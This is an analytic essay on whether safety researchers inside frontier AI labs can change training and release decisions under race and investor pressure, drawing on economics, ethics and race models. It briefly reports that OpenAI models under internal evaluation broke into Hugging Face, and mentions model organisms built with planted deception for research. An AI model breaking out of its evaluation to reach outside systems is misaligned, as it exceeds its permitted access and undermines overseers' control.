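# Race dynamics and investor pressure as limits on individual researchers' influence in AI companies

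## The objection and the decisions it concerns

Some people who fear that AI could do great harm take jobs at the companies building the most powerful systems, hoping to make those systems safer from within. The structural objection is that they cannot steer a company's largest decisions, such as when to train a new model and when to release it, because competition and the need for capital determine them. On this view, a company that moved more slowly, as its staff might prefer, would lose its place to a rival. The objection applies only to the hope of steering these decisions, and people may have other reasons to take or refuse the job.

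A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The word "lab" dates from when these organisations mostly did research. They now also sell products, and a researcher about to join one wrote in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* that they are best thought of as companies.

Safety researchers at a lab study how its models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some test whether a model could help a user make a weapon and whether the lab's safeguards would stop it. Some build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted fault, such as a tendency to deceive, so that colleagues can test remedies on them. Others study how people can supervise a system more capable than themselves, or work on interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing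 by examining its internal workings. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also lists risk-reducing jobs in writing a lab's rules for releasing models and in preventing theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

### Training a model and releasing it

To train a model, a lab runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights, at first until the model predicts text well. The model then attempts tasks in rounds of reinforcement learning, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly. Often, only the lab's own staff use the model for a period after training. The lab releases the model when it lets people outside the lab use it, usually through an app or a paid connection to the lab's computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)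 sorts safeguards by the same three stages: isolated test environments during research, close monitoring once staff use the model, and protection against misuse once the public does.

When executives approve a training run, the model does not exist yet, so anyone urging caution can cite only forecasts and experience with earlier models. By the time of release, they can also cite test results from the finished model. The two decisions also differ financially, because a training run uses chips and power that the lab has bought or promised to pay for, while a release starts to earn the money back. Each week of delay in releasing the model postpones that income.

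The dangers also differ, because holding a model back from the public keeps customers from misusing it but does nothing about what the model might do inside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in as one of two developments that had made the growing risks clear. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) noted that a model undergoing internal evaluation may not yet have finished its safety training.

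### Who takes each decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's procedure for releasing models. A group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. When it published this version, OpenAI explained that the advisory group works from written reports and judges how much risk remains.

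Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In 2026 OpenAI faced the decisions about training and release separately. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused certain frontier training in August after finding that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September OpenAI confirmed that rating in *Path to Astra* and turned to the stronger safeguards that a release would need. Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before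 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under that approach, a lab would have to justify continuing to train a model as well as launching it.

These arrangements change often. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework. The *Financial Times* had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

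Anthropic has also kept final decisions with senior leaders. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff compiled a report on what a new model could do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the danger thresholds to go ahead under existing protections. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause development whenever it sees fit. It has also promised regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and given the trust power to approve the outsiders who review its risk reports. Employees have a new channel for informal questions about possible breaches.

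Labs publish less about who approves the start of a training run. That decision is largely about allocating computing power, so it normally falls to the executives and research heads who control that allocation. Safety researchers design tests, write up findings and give advice, so any influence they have over a run or a launch depends on someone else's judgment.

That could still be a good deal of influence. The case for working inside an AI company assumes that a few companies may build the most consequential systems in history, perhaps within years, and that few people will be present when they do. An outsider with a useful finding has to publish it, get a busy lab to read it and hope that the lab acts on it. An insider has a shorter route, since convincing the people who matter is part of some manager's job, as the new recruit in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*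 pointed out. Insiders can also study models that nobody outside has seen. A careful insider might catch a misread test result, or persuade a hesitant executive to allow another month of checks, when that month matters more than years of work elsewhere. And if the systems will be built no matter who takes the jobs, it seems better for cautious people to hold some of those jobs.

### The four premises

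Someone who presses the structural objection can grant that the researcher might persuade the executive. The trouble, they would say, is that the executive is not free to act on the advice. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Rivals overtake a lab that slows alone.
2. Labs depend on capital that will not wait for a slower lab.
3. These pressures therefore settle training and release decisions.
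4. No individual researcher can change the pressures.

So an individual researcher cannot change the decisions.

Premise 1 concerns race pressure, the incentive to move faster or take less care because a rival may get ahead. Premise 2 concerns investor pressure, the influence that suppliers of capital and computing power have on a lab's choices through votes, contract terms or the threat to withhold funds. Either pressure can exist without the other, since a lab would still have rivals if its owner were very patient, and would still need money if it had no rival in sight.

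Premise 3 makes a stronger claim than the first two premises. It goes beyond saying that slowing down would hurt the lab and claims that the lab has no real choice, which the argument requires. Without Premise 4, a researcher who could not persuade one lab to slow down might still help make slowing down less harmful to labs, for instance by getting several to slow down together.

The conclusion applies only to a lab's decisions about training and release, and only to researchers considered individually.

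### How critics and advisers put it

Joe Rogero works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the race towards superhuman AI. *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025) is Rogero's reply to software engineers who had asked whether they should, and the answer is always no. Rogero argues that labs are under overwhelming institutional pressure to advance the state of the art, and that research that does not serve this goal struggles to survive there. Rogero also doubts that anyone can steer a lab from within, because the most reckless competitor sets the pace. A reformer would have to gain influence without absorbing the lab's outlook, push the whole organisation against its economic incentives, and then withstand the backlash for long enough to matter. Rogero thinks that people have already tried this and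 failed because the incentives were too strong.

The closest match to the four premises is Rogero's reply to a reader who felt that Anthropic, at least, was trying. Rogero stated premises 1 and 2 in one sentence, writing that if Anthropic did not keep up with companies like OpenAI, it would probably stop attracting investment and wither. Premise 3 appears a little later, where Rogero wrote that even if Anthropic's alignment researchers advised against training the next model, the company "could not afford to heed them for long".

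Rogero's wording is a bit more careful than the bare argument. "For long" leaves room for a short delay, and the essay's claim about individuals is that nobody *entering the field now* will be in a position to slow things down. In a separate comment, Rogero allowed that a few competent, safety-minded insiders may be worth having, though probably not one more researcher at Anthropic. Such insiders could help people outside learn what is going on if the labs become more secretive.

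Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) gave four reasons against safety jobs at the labs, one of which is that labs shift under competitive pressure. Its examples include DeepMind's merger with Google Brain to do research with commercial uses, and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable. When a lab shifts, Ellen argued, managers can instruct staff to do work they never signed up for, and the employee "can abide, or get fired". In the comments, Ellen described corporations as artificial structures that hire and fire workers as they compete for profit, and thought it naive to expect AI companies to escape competitive pressure.

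Rogero is talking mainly about what a lab can afford, while Ellen is talking mainly about an employee's ability to refuse work. Ellen's point applies most directly to which projects a researcher works on. It extends to decisions about training and release only if managers are no freer than their staff, which Ellen evidently believes.

Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at the labs. The organisation disagreed, replying that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step available for some of its readers. In its own review, it concludes that "it's complicated". It revised that review substantially in August 2024, using three surveys of people it regards as experts.

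80,000 Hours agrees with much of the critics' structural argument. It wrote that all the leading companies face the same commercial pressure to build more powerful AI quickly, and that this will make them behave more alike. It also wrote that complaining internally or resigning will in many cases make no difference and could backfire, and that wanting to influence a lab's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus. But 80,000 Hours does not accept premise 3. It expects labs to vary a good deal in how seriously they take catastrophic risks, partly because the views of employees, and above all of leaders, affect the trade-offs a company makes.

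When the case for joining a lab rests mostly on the value of the work itself, the structural objection does little to weaken it. An engineer who secures a model's weights against theft may reduce the risk even if the lab trains and releases every model on the dates it would have chosen without them.

### Two neighbouring objections

Critics of work at AI labs tend to make several complaints at once. Two of these are easy to confuse with the structural objection, and Rogero and Ellen each make at least one of them alongside it.

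One complaint is that working at a lab speeds up AI, leaving everyone less time to prepare. According to 80,000 Hours, the main reason not to take such a job is that it could add to the risk, by hastening AI or by helping to build dangerous systems. Even safety research can have this effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, made models easier to control but also more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. This complaint assumes that the researcher does make a difference, for the worse, whereas the structural objection is that the researcher's presence doesn't change the big decisions. Both can be true if an extra researcher speeds up the lab but can't change its direction.

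The other complaint is that money biases judgment. Lab employees often hold shares or options that gain value as the lab succeeds, and pay packages often reward staying, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours mentions the usual phrase, "golden handcuffs". *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* raises the concern that such incentives could shape a person's outlook well before they reach a senior post. The fear is that the researcher will stop wanting the careful choice. The structural objection concerns what the lab can do with good advice, so it would apply just as well to someone with no shares and perfect judgment.

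### Counterfactual influence

What the two sides disagree about is counterfactual influence, the difference between what a lab does with a given person in post and what it would have done without them. Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 1 March. A researcher notices a fault in one of the safety tests and asks for a rerun, and the model goes out on 15 March. It is tempting to credit the researcher with fourteen days. But perhaps, had the researcher never joined, a colleague would have spotted the same fault somewhat later, and the release would have slipped to 11 March anyway. Then the researcher's counterfactual influence on the release date is four days. With a quicker colleague it would have been zero. (How far someone else would have done the same work is a matter of replaceability.)

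In another version of the story, nobody else would have caught the fault, but a rival announces a launch for 2 March, and the executives, afraid of losing customers, release on 1 March as planned. The researcher was right about the test and no colleague could have taken their place, but they still did not affect the release date. Proponents of the structural objection think most attempts to slow a frontier lab from inside end this way.

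## What it means for pressure to determine a decision

Premise 3 holds that competition and the need for capital settle a lab's training and release decisions. That could mean at least three things:

- *One option.* Only one choice lets the lab survive.
- *Narrowing.* Pressure rules out some choices and leaves others open.
- *Same choice.* The lab could survive several choices, but nearly anyone who might be running it would make the same one.

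Suppose a lab has finished a model and could release it now, in a month or in a year. On the one-option reading, waiting even a month would ruin the lab. On the narrowing reading, the lab could survive waiting a month but not a year. On the same-choice reading, it could survive waiting a year, but almost every plausible chief executive would release now.

Only the one-option reading supports the conclusion that a researcher *cannot* change the decision, and even then the researcher might, though no one expects it, persuade the lab to accept ruin. Under the narrowing reading, the researcher still has a month to argue for. The same-choice reading supports only the weaker conclusion that researchers will seldom change the decision. If nineteen in twenty plausible executives would release now whatever their staff told them, a researcher who joins without knowing who will be in charge has at most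 a one-in-twenty chance of working for someone persuadable. A person who thinks the stakes are enormous might accept even those odds.

Critics of lab work can sometimes argue their case without the strongest reading. For example, Rogero's claim that Anthropic could not afford to heed its alignment researchers "for long" fits the narrowing reading.

### Selection by the market

The idea that competition can govern what companies do, whatever their managers intend, owes much to the economist Armen Alchian. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing anything about the travellers, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. Similarly, profitable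 companies survive, even if they were merely lucky, and loss-making ones disappear.

Alchian argued that a firm needs some profit to survive, which it gets by doing better than its actual competitors, even if it falls far short of the best possible result. As in a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Economists often draw the stronger conclusion that surviving firms act as if they maximised profit. On Alchian's account, the pace an AI lab must keep depends on how fast its rivals are actually going. If all the labs slowed down, none would have to fail.

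Selection also works on populations. An economist using Alchian's method predicts which kinds of firm will be common after conditions change, without predicting that any particular firm will change its ways. The method needs many varied firms and enough time for the unsuitable ones to fail. There are only a few frontier labs, so if one or two failed, nobody would learn much about which kinds of lab can survive.

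Alchian also explained why companies might behave alike even when competition doesn't force them to. Managers cannot know in advance which action will be most profitable, because each action could turn out in many ways. So they copy whatever seems to have worked for others, which also spares them from making a decision they might be blamed for. If every lab releases its models within weeks of finishing them, perhaps slower labs could not survive. But perhaps the labs are imitating one another, and a lab that waited longer would do fine. An outsider could not tell which explanation is right from release dates alone.

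*Multiple equilibria, bounded rationality, and the indeterminacy of economic outcomes*, a 2016 chapter, argues more directly that markets allow variety. It holds that firms with high and low productivity can survive in the same market, and that ethical or socially considerate firms can persist too. But this claim is about markets in general, and it is less reassuring if a small lead in AI lets a lab pull further ahead. Whether it does is a question for models of races.

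### One exit or several

The philosopher Spiro Latsis supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Situational determinism in economics* (1972). Mäki (2006) explains in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006* that in a single-exit situation, an agent's surroundings leave it only one course of action. An observer can then predict what the agent will do without knowing anything about its internal workings. In a multiple-exit situation, the agent has a real choice, so the observer needs to know how the organisation reaches decisions and what its members believe.

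The textbook single-exit case is perfect competition, in which many small firms sell identical goods at a price none of them can influence. A firm that charges more sells nothing. Latsis thought that economists had applied the same style of reasoning to markets where firms sell different products, without gaining new predictions, and recommended studying how firms actually decide. Mäki judges the economists less harshly because their models of such markets later proved fruitful in fields like international trade, but he thinks Latsis was right about the direction economics should take. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, says the distinction reveals how much economists want fully deterministic models. This is a useful warning here because economists may use a single-exit model to describe a market with several exits.

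The term "single exit" is also ambiguous. A common illustration is a spectator leaving a stadium, who could walk to any gate but will almost certainly use the nearest. Economists call this a single-exit case even though the other gates are open, so it illustrates the same-choice reading. Anyone who says that AI labs have a single exit should therefore say whether the labs have no other options or only less attractive ones.

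In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), Debra Satz and John Ferejohn argue that theories of rational choice often succeed because of the constraints people face, and reveal little about what people are thinking, according to Protevi's summary in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016). In such cases, an observer can ignore the particular individuals, because others in their place would behave the same way. Political parties, which compete for office, are much more predictable than individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risks because one bad harvest could kill them. Satz and Ferejohn found such theories "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

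An explanation of this kind can hold even when nobody in the company is thinking about competition. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes explaining how a pattern of behaviour arose from explaining why it is robust. For example, a chief executive might launch a model out of enthusiasm, but competition could still explain why a reluctant one would have launched it too. This is probably the best form of the same-choice reading, because it can still be true if a lab's leaders turn out to have had quite different motives.

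Frontier AI labs face some of the scarcity that Satz and Ferejohn had in mind, since they compete for chips, capital and a small pool of researchers. But the labs are few and large, and their products differ. Each lab's best move depends partly on what it expects the others to do, and its own actions may change their plans. Two competent executives could therefore disagree about how the same rivals will respond and reach different decisions.

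What executives believe about the race is therefore part of the situation. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, points out that analysts who explain behaviour by the agent's situation must reconstruct the situation the agent thought it was in. People can also be unsure what kind of problem they face. An executive who believes a rival is two weeks behind will feel more hurried than one who believes it is six months behind. If the rival is actually six months behind, a researcher who shows this to the first executive may change the release date without changing the pressure from the rival.

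Langlois also discusses the view that people are resourceful enough to alter the situations they are in. When the United States imposed a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, some drivers slowed down or travelled another way, while others bought radar detectors and CB radios so that they could go on speeding. The law's authors had not planned for that exit. A lab's staff may likewise find an option between launching and waiting, such as releasing a model to a few vetted customers first. (Resourcefulness is not always on the side of caution, as the drivers show.)

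On balance, the single-exit case, in which a company has only one viable option, fits the frontier AI market poorly for a delay of a few weeks. OpenAI paused certain frontier training in August 2026 and carried on competing afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the company having had only one option in that decision. The single-exit case is more plausible for larger choices, such as whether to stop training frontier models for several years while rivals continue.

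### Slack

Slack is the delay or cost a lab can bear without losing its position or its funding. The term comes from the study of organisations, where Richard Cyert and James March used it in 1963 for resources beyond what a firm needs to keep its owners, staff and other partners cooperating. In their theory, the amount of slack also affects how a firm searches for alternatives (Augier 2009, *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*).

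Suppose a lab could wait eight weeks before a rival took its customers, but its investors would withdraw after five. Its slack is five weeks, the shorter of the two limits. That leaves room for a three-week delay to rerun a safety test, but not for a ten-week delay. Slack can change without any decision by the lab. If the rival hits a technical problem and the investors relax, the ten-week delay may become possible.

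Managers with slack will not necessarily use it, and they may not be free to use it as they like. In *Managerial Discretion* (1987), Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein tried to reconcile scholars who thought that executives shape their companies with others who thought that executives are mostly constrained by circumstances. They argued that executives' influence varies with their room for action, which they called "discretion" and traced to the market, the organisation and the executive.

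In their account, an action is open to a manager only if the powerful parties around the company would tolerate it. A manager has more discretion when the company has spare resources, and in a growing market where products differ and success can take several forms. Heavy investment in fixed equipment reduces discretion, as does dependence on powerful outsiders. The manager's own character also matters, because some people notice options that others miss, or have the political skill to get them accepted.

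Frontier labs rate high on some of these factors and low on others. Their market is growing and nobody is sure which products will win, which gives executives more choice. But training takes enormous computing power, and the people who pay for it can object. Hambrick and Finkelstein's theory therefore supports no general conclusion about labs, but it suggests that the same pressure could leave one lab's executives with a lot of choice and another's with very little. This fits the narrowing reading better than the other two.

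### How much chief executives matter

If the same-choice reading were right about companies generally, replacing the chief executive should make little difference. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure this difference by estimating how much of the variation in many companies' profits over many years is associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. The share associated with the chief executive is called the "CEO effect".

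In their classic 1972 study, *Leadership and Organizational Performance*, Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor followed 167 large American corporations in 13 industries from 1946 to 1965. Changes of leadership accounted for 6.5% of the variation in sales, 7.5% in net income and 14.5% in profit margins. Industry and company together accounted for about half of the variation in margins. The study is weaker evidence that leaders hardly matter than many readers took it to be, because Lieberson and O'Connor credited leaders only with the variation that year, industry and company didn't explain, and the effect on margins grew when they allowed a few years for a leader's decisions to take hold.

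In *Has the "CEO effect" increased in recent decades?* (2015), Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick studied 60 years of American public companies, using more than 18,000 yearly observations. They found that the share of variation associated with the chief executive rose substantially over the period. If they are right, the older figures understate how much leaders matter now.

Markus Fitza had already argued in *The use of variance decomposition in the investigation of CEO effects* (2014) that such studies can credit chief executives with results that are due to chance. If a company's profits each year were pure chance, and four chief executives each served five of its twenty years, the differences between their average profits would account for, on average, 3/19 of the variation from year to year, or about 16%, even though none of them had any effect. After accounting for chance, Fitza estimated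 that chief executives explained only about 4 to 5% of the variation in company performance.

Alchian had given a similar warning about successful firms, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long winning streak is weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many people started.

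Quigley and Scott Graffin replied to Fitza in 2017 that the CEO effect is still well above chance when measured with a better statistical method. Fitza answered the same year that most of the measured effect is still due to chance. The size of the effect is disputed, but even the low estimate is above zero.

A bigger problem with applying any of these numbers to AI labs is that they measure profits, while the structural objection is about decisions. Two chief executives could release a model six months apart and earn about the same profit. The CEO effect on profit would then be nearly zero, even though the effect on the release date was large. We would expect this pattern in a lab with plenty of slack. A small CEO effect on profits therefore doesn't show that leaders all make the same choices.

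The studies also compare only executives whom boards appointed. If boards always pick executives with a similar appetite for growth, the executives will look interchangeable, and the data will not show what a very different person would have done.

The results give at best a rough upper limit on the average influence of staff. A chief executive can approve a launch or move chips from one project to another, while a safety researcher usually has to persuade someone with that power, so the typical researcher is unlikely to affect a company more than the typical chief executive does. But one researcher who finds a dangerous fault could matter more to a particular release than the chief executive's usual share would suggest. A 5% share of variation in profits also does not mean that a chief executive can change 5% of decisions.

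### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even when pressure leaves a decision open, the researcher who influences it may be replaceable, because someone else would have done the same work or made the same choice. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, arguing that someone equally able would otherwise take it.

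Glover distinguished the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes a very small one. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. At first each bandit steals one bowl. Later each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. Yet the villagers are as hungry as when the bandits stole whole bowls. Glover answered that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Many tiny contributions to safety would add up in the same way.

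Some outcomes, unlike the beans, can't be divided into small shares. A candidate either wins an election or loses it, and one extra vote usually doesn't change the result. Glover did not apply the sharing principle to true thresholds of this kind. A release decision can also have a threshold, if executives ignore the first nine researchers who object but delay the release when a tenth joins them.

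Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) replies that a person facing a threshold should consider the chance of being the one who crosses it. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, most purchases don't affect the next order, but one in 25 triggers a whole batch, so each purchase makes an average difference of one chicken. Mark Budolfson's *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2019) objects that real supply chains contain buffers and waste, so the chance of triggering an order can be far smaller than this arithmetic implies. For a researcher at a lab, the chance of being decisive depends on whether any number of objections would delay the release. If pressure leaves only one option the company can survive, no number will, and the chance is zero.

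Suppose a lab is hiring someone to review its safety tests, and ten tests a year contain a serious flaw. The best candidate would catch nine of the flaws, and the runner-up would catch eight. If the best candidate takes the job, their counterfactual influence is one flaw a year, because the runner-up would have caught the other eight.

Now suppose executives act on only half of the reported flaws, because fixing the rest would take longer than the lab's slack allows. The best candidate's influence falls to half a flaw a year. If executives could never act, it would be zero, however careless the runner-up was. Replaceability and pressure therefore reduce a researcher's influence separately, and a defender of lab work has to show that some influence remains after both.

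The result depends on how quickly the lab could fill the post. If the post would stay empty for three months without the best candidate, the runner-up would catch only six flaws in the first year. The best candidate would then add three, of which executives would act on one and a half. So a small gap in ability can matter less than a shortage of applicants. A full account would also include what the best candidate gave up elsewhere and what the runner-up did instead.

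The replacement may also be a lot worse. In 1973, Bernard Williams described such a case, in which a chemist called George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. George knows that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on overall welfare, seem bound to tell George to take it. Williams thought this missed something, because a person's own projects and convictions are not just inputs to a calculation. Someone could accept every number in the hiring example and still decline to work at a lab because of their own projects or convictions.

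In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill used replaceability to defend taking a well-paid job in a morally controversial industry and giving much of the salary away. He argued that someone else would have done the job anyway, but probably would not have donated the money. The argument depends on the good a person does being harder to replace than the harm. A safety researcher whose work also speeds up a lab can make the same argument only if the runner-up for the job would have sped up the lab as much but done less to make it safe.

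## Why a lab that slows alone might be overtaken

Premise 1 is that rivals overtake a lab that slows alone. Few people dispute a mild version of this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster ones, for example by losing market share while they delay a release for more tests. Whether that disadvantage should stop a lab from slowing depends on what its rivals would do and how bad losing would be. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out.

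### Two labs and four payoffs

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to Lab A, and the second is its value to Lab B.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing together. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the dilemma with nuclear weapons. A country loses 1 by building them, but can take 2 from the other country if the other doesn't build them.

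Now suppose that if either lab races, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. This halves the expected value of every outcome in which a lab races.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A now does better by matching whatever B does, so slowing together and racing together are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or sometimes a trust dilemma. The first name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to chase a hare in case the others leave. With these numbers, A should slow if it thinks the chance that B will slow is above one in three. If the risk of disaster were 30%, A would need to be about 78% sure that B would slow. If the risk were below 25%, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

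A lab that slows alone gets the worst outcome in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so the two games are easy to confuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows together, while any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. To tell which game the labs are in, we would have to know whether a lab would slow if it were certain that its rivals were slowing.

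*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, quotes remarks that two lab heads made at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said "I would prefer that," but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken at face value, these are the preferences of players in a stag hunt, who would rather cooperate as long as everyone else does. However, an executive who secretly planned to race while everyone else paused would have every reason to say the same thing.

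The two games call for different agreements. In a stag hunt, reliable information can be enough, since A wants to slow once inspectors confirm that B has slowed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that a conditional promise can also work, because if A credibly commits to slowing provided that B does, B has good reason to commit as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even after learning that B had slowed, so the agreement would also need a penalty big enough to make racing unattractive. In the first table, that means a fine of more than 1.

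### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

The tables leave out how far ahead a lab is and how much care it might give up to keep its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that includes both, and much of the later work builds on it.

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

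Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team's payoff is 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out what the teams would do under three conditions:

- *No information.* No team knows anyone's capability, including its own.
- *Private information.* Each team knows only its own capability.
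- *Public information.* Every team knows everyone's capability.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the first condition resembled AI research at the time, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Take two teams with public information, and let Δ (delta) be the leader's lead, measured here in capability rather than time. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by taking less care, with a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ. Since a working AI is worth 1 and a disaster 0, this is also what overtaking is worth to the follower.

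If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e). The follower overtakes only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it raises its safety level s to Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. If Δ/e is more than 1, it chooses total safety (s = 1). This matches the result in the paper.

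With enmity 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with a level just under 0.1. That would end in disaster about nine times in ten, but at enmity 1 the follower has nothing to lose, because it gets 0 if the leader succeeds. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the lead is still 0.1 but enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.2, which lowers the risk to 80%.

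The follower does not overtake in any of these cases. The leader cuts precautions until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the follower, and so stays ahead. In the model, then, the threat of being overtaken could make a lab less careful even if nobody ever saw a careful lab fall behind. The pressure also depends on the size of the lead. At enmity 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can take every precaution and still win.

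### Why more teams and more information can add to the danger

The paper also has formulas for larger numbers of teams and for teams that know less. With enmity 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, they give these risks of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 0% | 60% |
| **Private information** | 33% | 67% |
| **Public information** | 42% | 67% |

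When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the best two are likely to be closer together, which leaves the leader less room for safety. When teams have no information about capabilities, extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, and its own carelessness matters only if it wins. A team wins one time in five in a field of five, rather than one time in two in a field of two, but taking a little less care improves its chance of winning by the same amount in either field.

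As an exception, adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Information about teams' capabilities can raise the danger because it shows teams when cutting safety would help them win. A team without this information can expect a slight cut in safety to improve its chances only slightly. A team that knows it is just behind can work out how much safety it would have to give up to take the lead, and the leader can work this out too. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Public information, where every team knows every team's capability, is sometimes safer than private information, where each team knows only its own, if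 enmity between teams is low and capability has little effect on who wins.

### The assumptions behind the result

Four assumptions matter most here:

- *One prize.* There is a single race to a single finish, with no later products to compete over.
- *Winner takes all.* The team that finishes first gets the whole prize, however narrow its win.
- *Care always costs speed.* Every addition to safety lowers a team's score by the same amount.
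- *No agreements.* Teams choose for themselves and cannot make binding promises.

The last assumption rules out unilateral commitments as well as treaties. In the example with enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.2. If it could irrevocably commit to total safety, the follower would win with a safety level of just under 0.9, and the risk of disaster would fall from 80% to about 10%. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would be about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than twice what it gets by winning.

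The leader can't get this outcome without a way to commit. Once the follower had settled on 0.9, the leader could win by reducing its own safety slightly, the follower would respond, and the race to the bottom would start again. At enmity 1 the leader would not want to commit, because it gets nothing from a rival's success. So even in this bleak model, a team that lets itself be overtaken can come out better off, provided it does not mind too much who wins.

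### When coming second is worth something

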